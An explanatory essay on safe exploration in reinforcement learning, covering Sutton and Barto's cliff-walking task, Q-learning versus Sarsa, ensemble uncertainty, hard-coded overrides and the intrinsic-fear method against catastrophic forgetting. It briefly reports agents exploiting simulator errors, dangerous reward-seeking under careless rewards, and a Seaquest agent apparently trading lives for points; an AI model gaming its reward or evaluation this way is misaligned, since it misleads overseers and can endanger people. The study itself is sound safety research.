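# Why reinforcement learning agents need past experience to act safely in unseen situations

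## Learning by trial and error, and the two problems it creates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting, receiving a numerical score for the results, and increasingly choosing the actions that earn the highest total score over time. Researchers have used it to build programs that play backgammon and Go, legged robots that cross rough ground, and racing drones. Because the program isn't given a list of correct actions, it finds out that an action is bad by trying it.

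Learning by trial and error creates two safety problems for such a program. First, it has to try actions before it has any evidence about them, and some of those trials will do damage. Second, outside toy tasks, almost every situation it meets is new in some respect, so it has to apply what it learned from earlier trials to cases it never tried. It therefore needs experience to act safely, but some of the trials that provide it do damage. How much experience, its own or others', does it need before it can act safely in a new situation?

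### Agent, reward and return

In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) call the learner the "agent" and everything it interacts with the "environment". A robot's motors and sensors usually count as part of the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each available action in each state, and the agent learns by changing those probabilities based on experience.

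What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Many tasks have no natural end, and there the plain sum could be infinite, so Sutton and Barto usually work with a discounted one:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the next reward and $\gamma$, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a fall gives a reward of −1 and will happen on the tenth step from now. It adds about −0.39 to the current return if $\gamma = 0.9$, but only about −0.002 if $\gamma = 0.5$. Whoever picks the discount rate therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, how far off a danger can be and still affect what the agent does.

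The value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the expected return if the agent starts there and follows $\pi$, $v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$. Each action in each state has a value defined in a similar way. The agent does not know these values, so it keeps estimates of them, called its value function, which it can improve by, for example, averaging the returns that followed each visit to a state. The return at each step equals the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the following step. A low value at the edge of a pit therefore also lowers the values of the states that lead there, so an agent with good estimates can turn away several steps before it reaches the edge.

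This set-up matters for safety because it lets an agent accept a bad outcome in exchange for enough reward. Sutton and Barto describe an office robot that earns +1 for every empty can it collects and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Without discounting, the robot comes out ahead if each extra rescue lets it collect four more cans. That trade is acceptable for flat batteries, but some outcomes are catastrophes, which must never happen, or only with a very small probability. Expected return treats them like any other loss. A designer can attach a huge negative reward to a catastrophe, but the expectation multiplies that number by the catastrophe's probability, so a steady enough gain can still outweigh it.

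### Why the agent has to try things

An alternative to trial and error is supervised learning, the most widely studied kind of machine learning, in which a program learns from examples that a knowledgeable person has labelled with the right answer. Sutton and Barto object that in interactive tasks it is seldom practical to get examples that are both correct and representative of all the situations in which the agent will have to act. In unfamiliar situations, where learning would help most, the agent has to learn from its own experience, but these are also the situations where a trial is most likely to go badly.

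In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich compare the learner to someone looking for a phone signal where coverage is poor. Each reading shows how good the signal is at the current spot, but not where it is best or even which way to walk, so the caller has to wander around. Next time, the caller remembers the good spot and goes straight to it. They describe reinforcement learning as this combination of search and long-term memory, with the learner searching less as it remembers more.

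They also argue that nobody can establish which of two actions is better without examining both, because being better is a relation between them. By contrast, someone looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory can stop on seeing the name, because being that name is a property of the entry itself. I think the argument is logically sound but narrower than it looks.

Somebody must have examined the worse action somewhere, but this agent may not have to do it, and nobody may have to do it in the real world. A simulator, a log of other people's accidents, or a person who already knows the answer could supply the comparison.

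An agent that learns only from its own trials must choose at each step between exploiting, which means taking the action that looks best so far, and exploring, which means taking another action to learn about it. Sutton and Barto study this conflict in its simplest form, a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. They generated 2,000 such problems with ten machines each and had several agents make 1,000 choices in each problem. An agent that always exploited levelled off at a reward of about 1 per step, when the best possible was about 1.55. It found the best machine in only about a third of the problems. In the others, the best machine paid poorly the first few times the agent tried it, and the agent never chose it again.

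Agents that explored a little did better in the long run. The simplest rule, ε-greedy, exploits most of the time but, with a small probability ε, picks at random among all the actions. With ε at 0.1, the agent usually found the best machine sooner but never chose it more than 91% of the time, because a tenth of its choices stayed random. With ε at 0.01, the agent improved more slowly but would eventually have overtaken the one with ε at 0.1.

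A wasted pull on a slot machine does little harm, but Sutton and Barto also describe a version of the problem in which a doctor chooses between experimental treatments for a series of seriously ill patients, and the reward is each patient's survival or well-being. Exploring then means giving a patient a treatment that the doctor believes is worse. With ten treatments and ε at 0.1, each treatment other than the current favourite goes to one patient in a hundred on average, even if it has killed everyone who took it.

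More refined rules direct exploration better, but they raise a safety concern. One of them, upper-confidence-bound selection, adds a bonus to each action's estimate that grows with the uncertainty about it, and ranks any untried action first. Another starts every estimate far too high, so the agent tries all the actions and lowers each estimate as real rewards come in. Both rules encourage the agent to try actions it knows little about, which is sensible with slot machines. At the edge of a roof, uncertainty should instead be a reason for caution. The danger grows once actions have lasting consequences, as in the textbook grid beside a cliff, where two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, deal differently with the chance of a random step.

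### Gathering experience without doing harm

At the end of their book, Sutton and Barto name safety as one of the most pressing areas for future research. They worry that an agent may learn the wrong behavior, because a carelessly designed reward can lead it to earn reward in unexpected and even dangerous ways. They also worry that it may harm its environment, other agents or itself while it is still gathering the experience it needs to find a good policy. They say the realistic aim is to keep the probability of harm acceptably low. How low that is depends on the harm. It may be acceptable for a warehouse robot to scrape a shelf occasionally, but not for a chemical plant's controller to cause even one explosion.

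In most applications in 2018, agents learned their policies in simulators. Sutton and Barto acknowledge that a simulator lets an agent explore without causing real damage and easily gather almost unlimited experience, usually faster than in real time. But it is often difficult, and sometimes impossible, to simulate the world faithfully enough for the resulting policy to work well and safely in the real world. This is hardest when the outcome depends on how people behave, as in education, healthcare, transport and public policy.

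*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field seven years later, and both parts of that judgement still hold. Simulators now run thousands of robots in parallel, and drones trained in them have beaten human champions. But every simulator simplifies the real world. A real battery's voltage drops under load, which leaves the motors weaker than they were in simulation, and few simulators model batteries at all. Simulated people are mostly simple figures with preset movements. A policy can also score well in training by exploiting the simulator's errors, and transferring it to a real robot may then endanger the robot and people nearby. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a simulator doesn't have to copy the world perfectly. Transfer can succeed if the policy tolerates the differences, so the range of conditions the agent met in training is important.

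Sutton and Barto also appeal to control engineering. Engineers have had to manage the risk of harm since they first used automatic control where a controller's behaviour can be catastrophic, such as in an aircraft or a delicate chemical process. They call the conflict between exploring and exploiting "dual control", because they have to identify a system while also controlling it. Barto and Dietterich trace the term to work from 1965. Engineers rely on careful modelling of the system, checks on the model and extensive testing, along with theory about controllers that adapt when the system is only partly known. Sutton and Barto want reinforcement learning to adapt and extend these methods, and they acknowledge that the guarantees hold only as far as the assumptions behind them do.

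This appeal is reasonable, but it does not remove the need for prior experience. A validated model of an aircraft is built from past measurements, some of them from flights that went wrong. Control engineering offers a disciplined way to use those measurements. Sutton and Barto advise against putting such prior knowledge in a learning agent's reward, which should express what the agent is to achieve, not how. The initial value function and the initial policy are better places for it. A prior policy is a cautious policy, obtained from a simulator or recorded data, that the agent has before it starts learning in the real environment.

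### Carrying experience over to new states

In a small task, an agent can keep a table with one entry per state and fill it in as it learns. In the tasks that interest Sutton and Barto, almost every state the agent encounters is new to it. They note, for example, that there are far more possible camera images than atoms in the universe. The agent therefore has to generalise, using what it learned in some states to choose actions in others, which makes learning harder. It usually does this through function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula or neural network shared by all states. The formula or network has far fewer adjustable numbers, called weights, than there are states, so changing one weight changes the estimates for many states at once.

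A small example shows what this buys and what it costs. An agent moves through rooms and describes each by two features, "lava ahead" and "wall on the left", which are 1 when present and 0 when absent. Its estimate of a room's value is the sum of the weights of the features present. After each visit it adjusts the weights by the rule that Sutton and Barto give for this linear case:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,[\,U - \hat v(s)\,]\,x(s)$$

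Here $U$ is the target, the result the agent got, $\hat v(s)$ is its estimate, $x(s)$ is the list of features, and $\alpha$ is the step size, here 0.5. The weights for lava and wall both start at 0. The agent enters a room with both features and falls, so the target is −1 and the error is −1. Multiplying the error by the step size gives a change of −0.5, which brings each weight to −0.5. Later the agent visits a room with only a wall and nothing happens, so the target is 0. The error is +0.5, and the wall's weight rises to −0.25.

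| Room | Estimate after the fall | Estimate after one safe visit to a wall-only room | Estimate from a table, after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava and wall, where it fell | −1 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Lava only, never visited | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Wall only | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |

With shared weights, the agent correctly predicts danger in a room with lava that it has never entered. With a table, it would have to fall once in every such room to learn the same thing. The shared weights also cause the agent to wrongly predict danger from walls, and to reduce this error it had to encounter a wall without lava and come to no harm.

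The safe visit also raised the agent's estimate for the room where it fell from −1 to −0.75, though that room had not changed. More safe visits would bring the wall's weight close to 0 but leave lava's at −0.5, half the true penalty for a fall. To correct lava's weight from its own experience, the agent has to fall again, which moves that weight to −0.75 but also brings back half of the false alarm. If a designer had set the lava weight to −1 at the start, the agent would have avoided all of these falls.

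False alarms and missed dangers also differ in how they get corrected. An agent that avoids low-rated rooms will not make the safe visit that would show that the wall is harmless, so the false alarm can last indefinitely, just as the slot-machine player never went back to the machine that had disappointed it. The agent misses out on reward as a result. An agent that rates a dangerous room too highly will walk in and learn from the accident that the rating was wrong, which is too late if the accident is a catastrophe.

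Separate weights also cannot capture how features combine, however much data the agent has. Suppose some lava is harmless because it lies behind glass. A third feature, "glass", would need a weight of +1 to cancel the lava, but then an empty room with a glass panel would score as if it held a prize. Sutton and Barto give the example of a pole balanced on a cart, where a fast swing is bad if the pole is already leaning far over and good if it is coming upright. Adding a feature for the combination solves the problem, and they describe choosing such features as a way to build in prior knowledge. A neural network can learn combinations itself, but it learns them from the situations that came up in training.

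### How new is the new situation?

A situation can be unseen in different ways. The easiest case is a new state in a known environment, such as a room the agent never entered in a familiar building. A harder case is a new environment with known dangers, such as a building with a different layout but the same lava and walls. The hardest case is a new kind of danger. If a room has an electrified floor but neither "lava ahead" nor "wall on the left" is present, the formula returns 0, as it does for an empty room.

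*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes similar distinctions, but bases them on probability distributions. It separates research that trains and tests in the same environment from research that tests in new environments, drawn either from the training distribution or from a different one. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, researchers usually train an agent on 200 levels and test it on the full range. These distinctions don't quite match the ones that matter for safety, because a different distribution may contain only familiar dangers in new arrangements, and a rare danger can belong to the training distribution but be missing from all 200 training levels.

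At the time of the survey, policies often did badly on levels that differed only slightly from those in training. Kirk and colleagues also doubt that anyone can improve generalisation in every setting, since a change that helps in some could hurt in others. What helps depends on assumptions about how the new situations resemble the old ones. The lava agent has no such assumption about the electrified floor. At best, it could have some sign that its estimate of 0 isn't based on any experience.

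Learned models do not provide that sign by default. *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that they can be confidently wrong about situations absent from their training. They lack a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited experience and shrinks as data arrive, unlike the randomness of a dice roll, which no amount of training removes. A common way to estimate it is to train an ensemble, several models that learn the same task separately, and measure how much they disagree. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) applies this method to a group of reinforcement learning agents.

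The lava rooms show why it can work. Suppose several copies of the agent have a further feature, "humming floor", with a different random starting weight in each copy, and all of them train in buildings where no floor hums. Training will bring their lava weights closer together but leave their humming weights unchanged, so the copies will give different estimates when they first meet a humming floor. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), a paper on simulated driving, similarly describes ensemble members as disagreeing where training data are sparse and converging in well-visited regions.

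But the copies can disagree only about something that affects their inputs. If the floor is electrified but silent, they will all return the same confident estimate. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* raises this problem for vehicles hidden from view, which may produce no disagreement when the visible traffic is easy to predict. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which an ensemble predicts the course of a simulated block-pushing task from only the first image and the planned actions. A shove to the block halfway through the task changes what happens but not either input, so the predictions and the disagreement among them stay the same.

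## Walking beside a cliff: what exploration costs

The cliff-walking task in Sutton and Barto's textbook takes place on a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, moving one cell up, down, left or right at each step. The ten cells between the two corners are the cliff. An ordinary step gives a reward of −1, so a longer route gives a lower total. A step into the cliff gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start. Rewards are not discounted, so the return of an episode (one trip to the goal) is the sum of its rewards.

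The shortest route goes up one cell, along the row beside the cliff and down to the goal. It takes 13 steps, for a return of −13. A detour along the top row takes 17.

Moves in this grid always work as intended, so an agent that never explored could walk along the edge without falling. Sutton and Barto's agents explore using ε-greedy choice with ε = 0.1. In any cell, each of the four moves therefore has a 0.025 chance of being chosen at random, and beside the cliff one of those moves goes over the edge.

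### Two rules for learning from a step

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, and Sarsa, which Rummery and Niranjan introduced in 1994, both keep a table of estimated returns $Q(s,a)$, one for each action in each state. After every step, both correct the entry for the action just taken:

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\,[\,R + \gamma \max_a Q(S',a) - Q(S,A)\,]$$

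$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\,[\,R + \gamma\, Q(S',A') - Q(S,A)\,]$$

Here $S$ is the state, $A$ is the action, $R$ is the reward, $S'$ is the next state, and $A'$ is the action the agent chooses there. Sarsa is named after these five letters. The step size is $\alpha$, and the discount rate $\gamma$ is 1 in this task. The rules differ only in the term for the value of the next state. Q-learning uses the value of the best action there, whatever the agent does next, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent chooses, which is sometimes random.

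Suppose the agent moves right into the fifth cell along the edge, seven steps from the goal. Suppose also that its table already holds the correct values for an agent that never makes a random move. In that cell, "right" is worth −7, "up" and "left" are worth −9 each, and "down" is worth −113 (−100 for the fall and −13 for starting again).

Q-learning takes the best of these, −7, and adds the −1 for the step, so its target is −8 even when the agent's next move takes it over the edge. Sarsa's target is −8 92.5% of the time, −10 5% of the time and −114 2.5% of the time, which averages −10.75. This lower figure feeds into the value of the cell before, which is lowered further by that cell's own chance of a fall, so Sarsa gradually learns low values for the whole edge.

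Q-learning keeps −113 in the entry for "down" in that cell, but it scores the cell by its best action, so that entry doesn't affect the score. The agent's table correctly rates stepping off as terrible. It also rates standing next to the drop as fine, which is correct for an agent that never steps off, but this agent does so one time in forty.

Researchers call Sarsa an on-policy method because it estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including its random moves. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of a different policy, one that always takes the action it estimates to be best. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of methods for training language models, still uses the cliff example to explain the distinction.

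A third method, Expected Sarsa, replaces the next action's value with the average value of all the actions the agent might take, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, its target is always −10.75. Van Seijen, Van Hasselt and colleagues tested it on the cliff in *A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa* (2009) and found that it beat both other methods at every step size they tried. The grid has no randomness, so averaging over the agent's choices removes all noise from the updates, and the step size can be as high as 1. Ordinary Sarsa did badly in the long run with large step sizes, because its estimates diverged.

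### The price of walking along the edge

Ten cells on the shortest route lie directly above the cliff. Ignoring sidesteps, the agent gets past all ten with probability $0.975^{10} \approx 0.776$, so about 22% of its passes end in a fall. An agent that falls has to cross again and may fall again, so it falls about 0.29 times per completed trip on average. At 100 points a fall, it loses about 29 points per trip, compared with 4 extra points for the detour along the top row.

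Another route, through the second row from the top, takes 15 steps. An agent there falls only if it makes two consecutive random downward moves. The table roughly estimates the penalty each route adds per pass beyond the unavoidable 13 steps, for several values of ε. The estimates leave out sidesteps and the steps wasted before a fall, and they assume that an agent knocked towards the cliff heads straight back up.

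| ε | Edge row, 13 steps | One row higher, 15 steps | Top row, 17 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 54 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

How far an agent should stay from the cliff thus depends on how often it moves at random. Walking along the top row gives the highest return at ε = 0.3, while walking along the edge does at ε = 0.001. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows that at ε = 0.3 the Q-learning agent still walks right above the cliff, while the Sarsa agent keeps its distance.

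In Sutton and Barto's run, at ε = 0.1, Sarsa learned the route through the upper part of the grid. By the count above, the top row is slightly more cautious than the odds justify. The likely reason is noise in Sarsa's targets, which fluctuate with each random move, so a couple of unlucky falls can make the middle row look worse than it is.

Their learning curves run for 500 episodes. After the early episodes, Sarsa levels off at roughly −25 per episode and Q-learning at roughly −50. The rough count explains most of this. For Q-learning, thirteen steps and 29 points lost to falls make −42, and the rest comes from sidesteps, the steps walked before each fall, and random moves at the start. The start cell also borders the cliff, so a random step to the right from there sends the agent over the edge with either method.

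The curves are weak evidence. Sutton and Barto wrote under an earlier version of the figure, reproduced in lecture notes from McGill University (2026), that the curves came from a single run and were smoothed. Van Seijen and colleagues averaged results from the first 100 episodes over 50,000 runs and found that Q-learning still did worse than Expected Sarsa.

They also noticed that the Q-learning agent tends to walk well clear of the cliff early on, because it hasn't yet worked out the shortest route. As its estimates improve, it moves closer to the edge and falls more often as a result. On this task, then, more experience can make the agent's behaviour during learning more dangerous.

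### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards?

Switching exploration off after training reverses the ranking. The Q-learning agent then walks the edge without falling and scores −13, while the Sarsa agent keeps to its detour and scores −17 if it took the top row. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* notes that researchers often train a Q-learning agent with random moves and then evaluate it without them, or reduce ε to zero over a number of episodes. Whether Q-learning is the reckless method or the better one depends on whether falls during training matter, which they do on a real cliff but not in a simulator.

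If ε is gradually reduced, random moves eventually become so rare that Sarsa's average over the agent's real choices is almost the same as Q-learning's maximum, and the edge becomes the best route for both methods. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) proved that Sarsa reaches the optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and its choices become greedy in the limit. Setting ε to $c/n$ satisfies both conditions, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has visited the current state and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

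They also covered the case where ε stays fixed. Sarsa then converges to the best policy for an agent that will keep making those random moves, which Q-learning generally does not find. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also uses the cliff to show why this difference matters when exploration is costly.

The first condition matters for safety because "every action in every state" includes stepping off the cliff. Suppose the agent visits one edge cell 1,000 times. With ε fixed at 0.1, it makes 25 random downward moves there on average. With ε at $0.5/n$, it makes about one. After a million visits, the totals are 25,000 and about two. Shrinking ε prevents most of these falls, but the total never stops growing. The proof depends on that growth, so the theorem would no longer apply if the agent stopped making random downward moves after some fixed number.

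Singh and colleagues also assume that every state can be reached from every other. The grid meets this assumption only because a fall puts the agent back at the start, whereas a person who walks off a real cliff is unlikely to survive and learn from the fall.

Even a perfect schedule for ε controls only the randomness that the agent creates. Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, a standard software version of the task, has an optional slippery setting in which the agent sometimes moves at right angles to the direction it chose. An agent at the edge can then slide into the cliff even when it chooses to move along the edge. Q-learning would account for those falls, because they affect the reward and next state of the move it is scoring, and would leave out only the harm from the agent's later exploratory moves.

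An agent's objective can also make it cautious, independent of any random moves. In *Beyond Expectation* (2026), a paper on risk-sensitive learning, the agents maximise an exponential utility, which can give bad returns more weight than a plain average would. The risk-averse agent stayed farthest from the cliff, the risk-neutral one took an intermediate route, and the risk-seeking one walked right beside the edge. Those routes come from 15 evaluation episodes, so they show what the agents had learned to prefer, but not how many times they fell while learning it.

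According to *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), most existing safe reinforcement learning methods are on-policy, like Sarsa, because each update can enforce the safety limit directly when the policy that acts is also the policy being improved. The paper also describes keeping exploration within a cost limit as an open challenge.

Off-policy learning is not inherently unsafe, though. In *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025), on-policy and off-policy versions of one method both stayed within the safety limit throughout training on a task that involved balancing a pole on a moving cart. These results were averaged over five training runs, so individual runs may still have exceeded the limit.

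### Eleven falls for eleven lessons

Each fall corrects the agent's estimate for only one move in one cell. The agent can occupy 37 cells, with four moves in each, so its table has 148 entries. Eleven of these are for moves that lead into the cliff: the downward moves from the ten edge cells, and the move right from the start. With a step size of 0.5 and a table that starts at zero, the agent's first fall lowers one entry from 0 to −50, which is enough to make the agent avoid that move, but the entry for the same move in the next cell stays at 0.

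Under Sarsa, later updates also lower the value of moves that lead into a dangerous cell, because the agent might fall again from there. But the agent learns nothing about moving down from the next cell until it tries that move.

Starting the table at zero makes this worse. Every real return in this task is negative, so zero is an overestimate, which leads the agent to try every action. In an edge cell, once the agent has tried "right" and lost a point, "down" still has an estimate of zero. The agent will then choose to step off the cliff, even without a random move. If it visits all the edge cells often enough, it will step off from every one of them.

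The agent also has no way to notice that the eleven moves into the cliff have something in common. In Gymnasium's version, a state is a single number, the row times 12 plus the column, counting from zero. The cells along the cliff's edge are numbered 25 to 34, but the table treats 25 and 26 as separate labels, no more related than 25 and 3. If the cliff is moved up one row, the agent will walk into it because its table still describes the old grid. Shared features, as in the lava rooms, would help only if one of them marked the drop.

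### Why not forbid the move?

Anyone who can draw this grid can also have the program block the eleven moves into the cliff, even when the agent picks them at random. Q-learning could then walk along the edge at ε = 0.1 and lose little more than the penalty for its 13 steps.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) notes that real projects often hard-code a way to avoid dangerous exploration. Its example is a robot helicopter that learns to fly but has a fixed override. Whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground, the override takes control and spins the propellers to gain height. According to the paper, this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand.

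It fails, they argued, when the list of things that can go wrong is long or unknown, as it may be for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. But a rule doesn't have to list every dangerous state. "Never fly below five metres" covers infinitely many positions, including ones the helicopter has never been in, so it generalises far better than the table does after eleven falls. Similarly, a power grid with 40 switches has about a trillion possible settings, too many to check one by one, but a limit on the current in each line rules out many of them at once.

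Hard-coding fails because a rule covers only a kind of danger that somebody has already recognised and can measure, not because there are too many dangerous states. A helicopter with a perfect altitude rule has no protection against overhead cables, and if the override fires while it is flying under some, it will climb into them. The designers also need an exception for landing, and every exception is another place to make a mistake. Amodei and colleagues also argued that, even for the helicopter, a more principled method would simplify the design and reduce machine-specific engineering.

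An altitude rule, like a control engineer's model of an aircraft, draws on accidents that the agent never had. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. It takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer, but ε-greedy exploration doesn't use even that much, since it makes no attempt to avoid danger. They suspected that more sophisticated exploration could be worse, because an agent that follows a coherent bad plan may do more damage than one that acts at random. On the cliff, a single random step down from the top row is harmless, but a plan to find out what lies at the bottom of the grid could take the agent over the edge.

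The alternatives they reviewed mostly differ in where the knowledge comes from. An agent can start from an expert's demonstrations or explore in a simulator. It can explore freely inside a region where it can recover from even the worst action, such as the air well above the ground for a quadcopter. If it has a model of the environment and a trusted policy, it can try any action from which the trusted policy could recover, such as a dive that leaves time to pull out. Or it can ask a person before doing something risky, but it has to recognise which actions are risky enough to ask about, and it may need to ask too often or too fast for anyone to keep up.

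In 2016 this was largely a research agenda. Amodei and colleagues noted that nobody had yet tested deep neural networks with methods that optimise for risk instead of average return. They suggested building toy environments with a wide variety of physical and abstract pitfalls that a careful agent could predict from a pattern. They warned that without this variety, an agent might learn only the particular catastrophes in its training environments.

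## Atari agents that forget the accidents they have learned to avoid

The agents on the cliff kept their estimates in a table, but an agent that plays video games sees too many different screens for that and needs a neural network instead. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Gao and colleagues, 2016) showed that such an agent can learn to avoid an accident, forget how as it trains further, and have the accident again. The first version of the paper tested agents on two toy problems, and a 2018 revision added three Atari games and a theoretical analysis.

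### How a network loses a lesson

The agent studied was a deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network trained with the Q-learning rule. A DQN stores each step it takes in a replay memory. After every new step, it draws a small random batch of old steps and adjusts its weights to fit them. Reusing old steps makes learning more stable and reduces how much new experience the agent needs.

The network learns only from the steps in its memory. Suppose the memory holds the latest 100,000 steps and each batch draws 32 of them. While the agent falls once every 100 steps, the memory contains about 1,000 falls, and roughly one batch in four includes one. Once the agent falls only once every 50,000 steps, the memory contains two falls, and about one batch in 1,600 includes one. Keeping every step only delays the problem. After 10 million steps, those first 1,000 falls would appear in about one batch in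 300, and their share would keep shrinking.

All the other batches adjust the weights to fit safe states. In the lava rooms, a safe visit to one room raised the estimate for the room where the agent had fallen, and the same thing happens here on a larger scale. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, where "catastrophic" refers to how much the network forgets, not how much harm follows. According to Lipton and colleagues, this happens regardless of the network's design, and even an agent that used a simple linear formula would have the same problem.

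They invented a game, Adventure Seeker, that shows the cycle clearly. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, with positions running from 0 to 1. Each move shifts the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and earns a reward equal to the player's position. A player who goes past 0 or 1 falls off, which ends the episode. The solution is to move right when below a certain height and left when above it.

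The DQN quickly found a nearly optimal version of this policy. With more training, it collapsed into always moving right. By then it was training almost entirely on safe positions, where higher is better. It then fell, relearned to avoid falling, and then forgot again. Over time this cycle settled into a constant rate of falls per step, which further training did not reduce.

A table would avoid this, because changing one entry leaves all the others alone.

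### Why a larger penalty does not cure it

In Adventure Seeker, a player that falls loses only the rewards it would have earned later. A large penalty would add to that loss, but it can change the weights only when a batch includes a fall. Raising the penalty from 1 to 1,000 makes those updates larger but no more frequent, and once the agent stops falling, it gets no new examples to reinforce what it learned. Larger updates also have a greater effect on the estimates for nearby safe states.

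Later experiments support this. In *A Rule-Based Shield*, Shperberg, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a simulated car a very negative reward for each crash. This method did worse than most of the others they tried, and in some driving tasks it did worse than the same algorithm without the penalty. They explain that large penalties can make an agent either repeat mistakes because it forgets, or become too cautious because it overgeneralises.

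### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues instead trained a second network, the danger model, alongside the DQN. Given a state $s$, it outputs $F(s)$, the estimated probability that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps, which they call the fear radius. Training works as follows:

1. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the program adds the last few states, as many as the fear radius, to a danger buffer. It adds the earlier states to a safe buffer.
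2. After every step, it trains the danger model on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer, with a target of 1, and half from the safe buffer, with a target of 0.
3. It also trains the DQN on an ordinary batch from the replay memory, but subtracts a penalty from the target:

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\lambda$ is the "fear factor", which sets the size of the penalty. The formula leaves out the discount rate. If $s'$ is itself a catastrophe, the target is $r - \lambda$.

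Half-and-half sampling keeps the danger model from forgetting accidents, because danger states make up half of every training batch even if the last accident happened a million steps ago. The penalty also applies to states near the danger, which a careful agent still visits, so the DQN keeps receiving it without another accident. In Adventure Seeker, $\lambda$ was 40, so a position with an estimated danger of 10% carried a penalty of 4 points, while no step could earn more than 1.

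The fear radius had to be tuned. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a catastrophe occurs if the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps after only a few hundred catastrophes, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 for a typical plain DQN. Others did badly because their danger models detected danger only in the last five steps, when it was too late to save the pole. In the successful runs, the danger model often gave probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent was warned earlier.

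Lipton and colleagues therefore increased the radius to 20. But early episodes of Cart-Pole last fewer than 20 steps, so at first every state counted as dangerous and training failed. They solved this by raising $\lambda$ gradually from zero over the first million steps.

### What the fear can cost

A penalty for going near danger might make an agent avoid so much that it earns little reward, but Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on this loss. Let $\varepsilon$ be the fraction of time that the best policy for the original task spends in danger states (not the exploration rate, as in the cliff example), and let every reward lie between 0 and 1. The best policy for the task with the fear penalty then earns an average reward within $\lambda\varepsilon$ of the original optimum.

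The fear penalty would lower the original best policy's score by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ per step. The best policy for the task with fear scores at least as high as the original one when both are penalized, and removing the penalty cannot lower its score.

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value used for the Atari games, and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With $\lambda = 40$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it is at most 0.04. But with $\lambda = 40$ and $\varepsilon = 0.025$, the limit is 1, which is the full range of possible rewards, so it guarantees nothing. Adventure Seeker may well be such a case, because its rewards are highest next to the drop. The paper gives the example of a robot barber that gets better feedback for a closer shave, which draws it towards the angle and pressure that would cut someone.

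The theorem limits how much reward the agent can lose by being cautious, but not how many catastrophes it can have. It also assumes that the danger model is fixed and that the agent finds the best policy. A second theorem covers a danger model learned from data, with an error that shrinks as the data grow. An appendix adds another possible loss, because each change of policy changes which states the agent visits, the same shift that causes the forgetting.

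### Results on two toy problems and three Atari games

In the Atari games, Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe.

| Task | Catastrophe | Fear radius | Intrinsic fear compared with a plain DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | Falling off the hill | 5 | All agents stopped falling within 14 runs; the DQN kept falling at a constant rate |
| Cart-Pole | Dropping the pole or leaving the screen | 20 | Far fewer catastrophes; the DQN again settled at a constant rate |
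| Seaquest | Hitting a fish or running out of oxygen | 5 | Much higher score, but a similar rate of lost lives |
| Asteroids | Hitting an asteroid | 5 | Clearly better performance |
| Freeway | Being hit by a car | 5 | Learned quickly to cross the road; the DQN scored zero |

The toy problems give the best evidence that the fear penalty prevents forgetting. In Freeway, the plain DQN never crossed the road in the few thousand episodes it had, so it had no good policy to forget. The fear penalty helped there by giving the agent a useful training signal long before it scored its first point.

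The worrying result is from Seaquest, where Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a way to trade lives for points. With a fear factor of only 0.5, that trade can be worthwhile, as it could be for Sutton and Barto's office robot.

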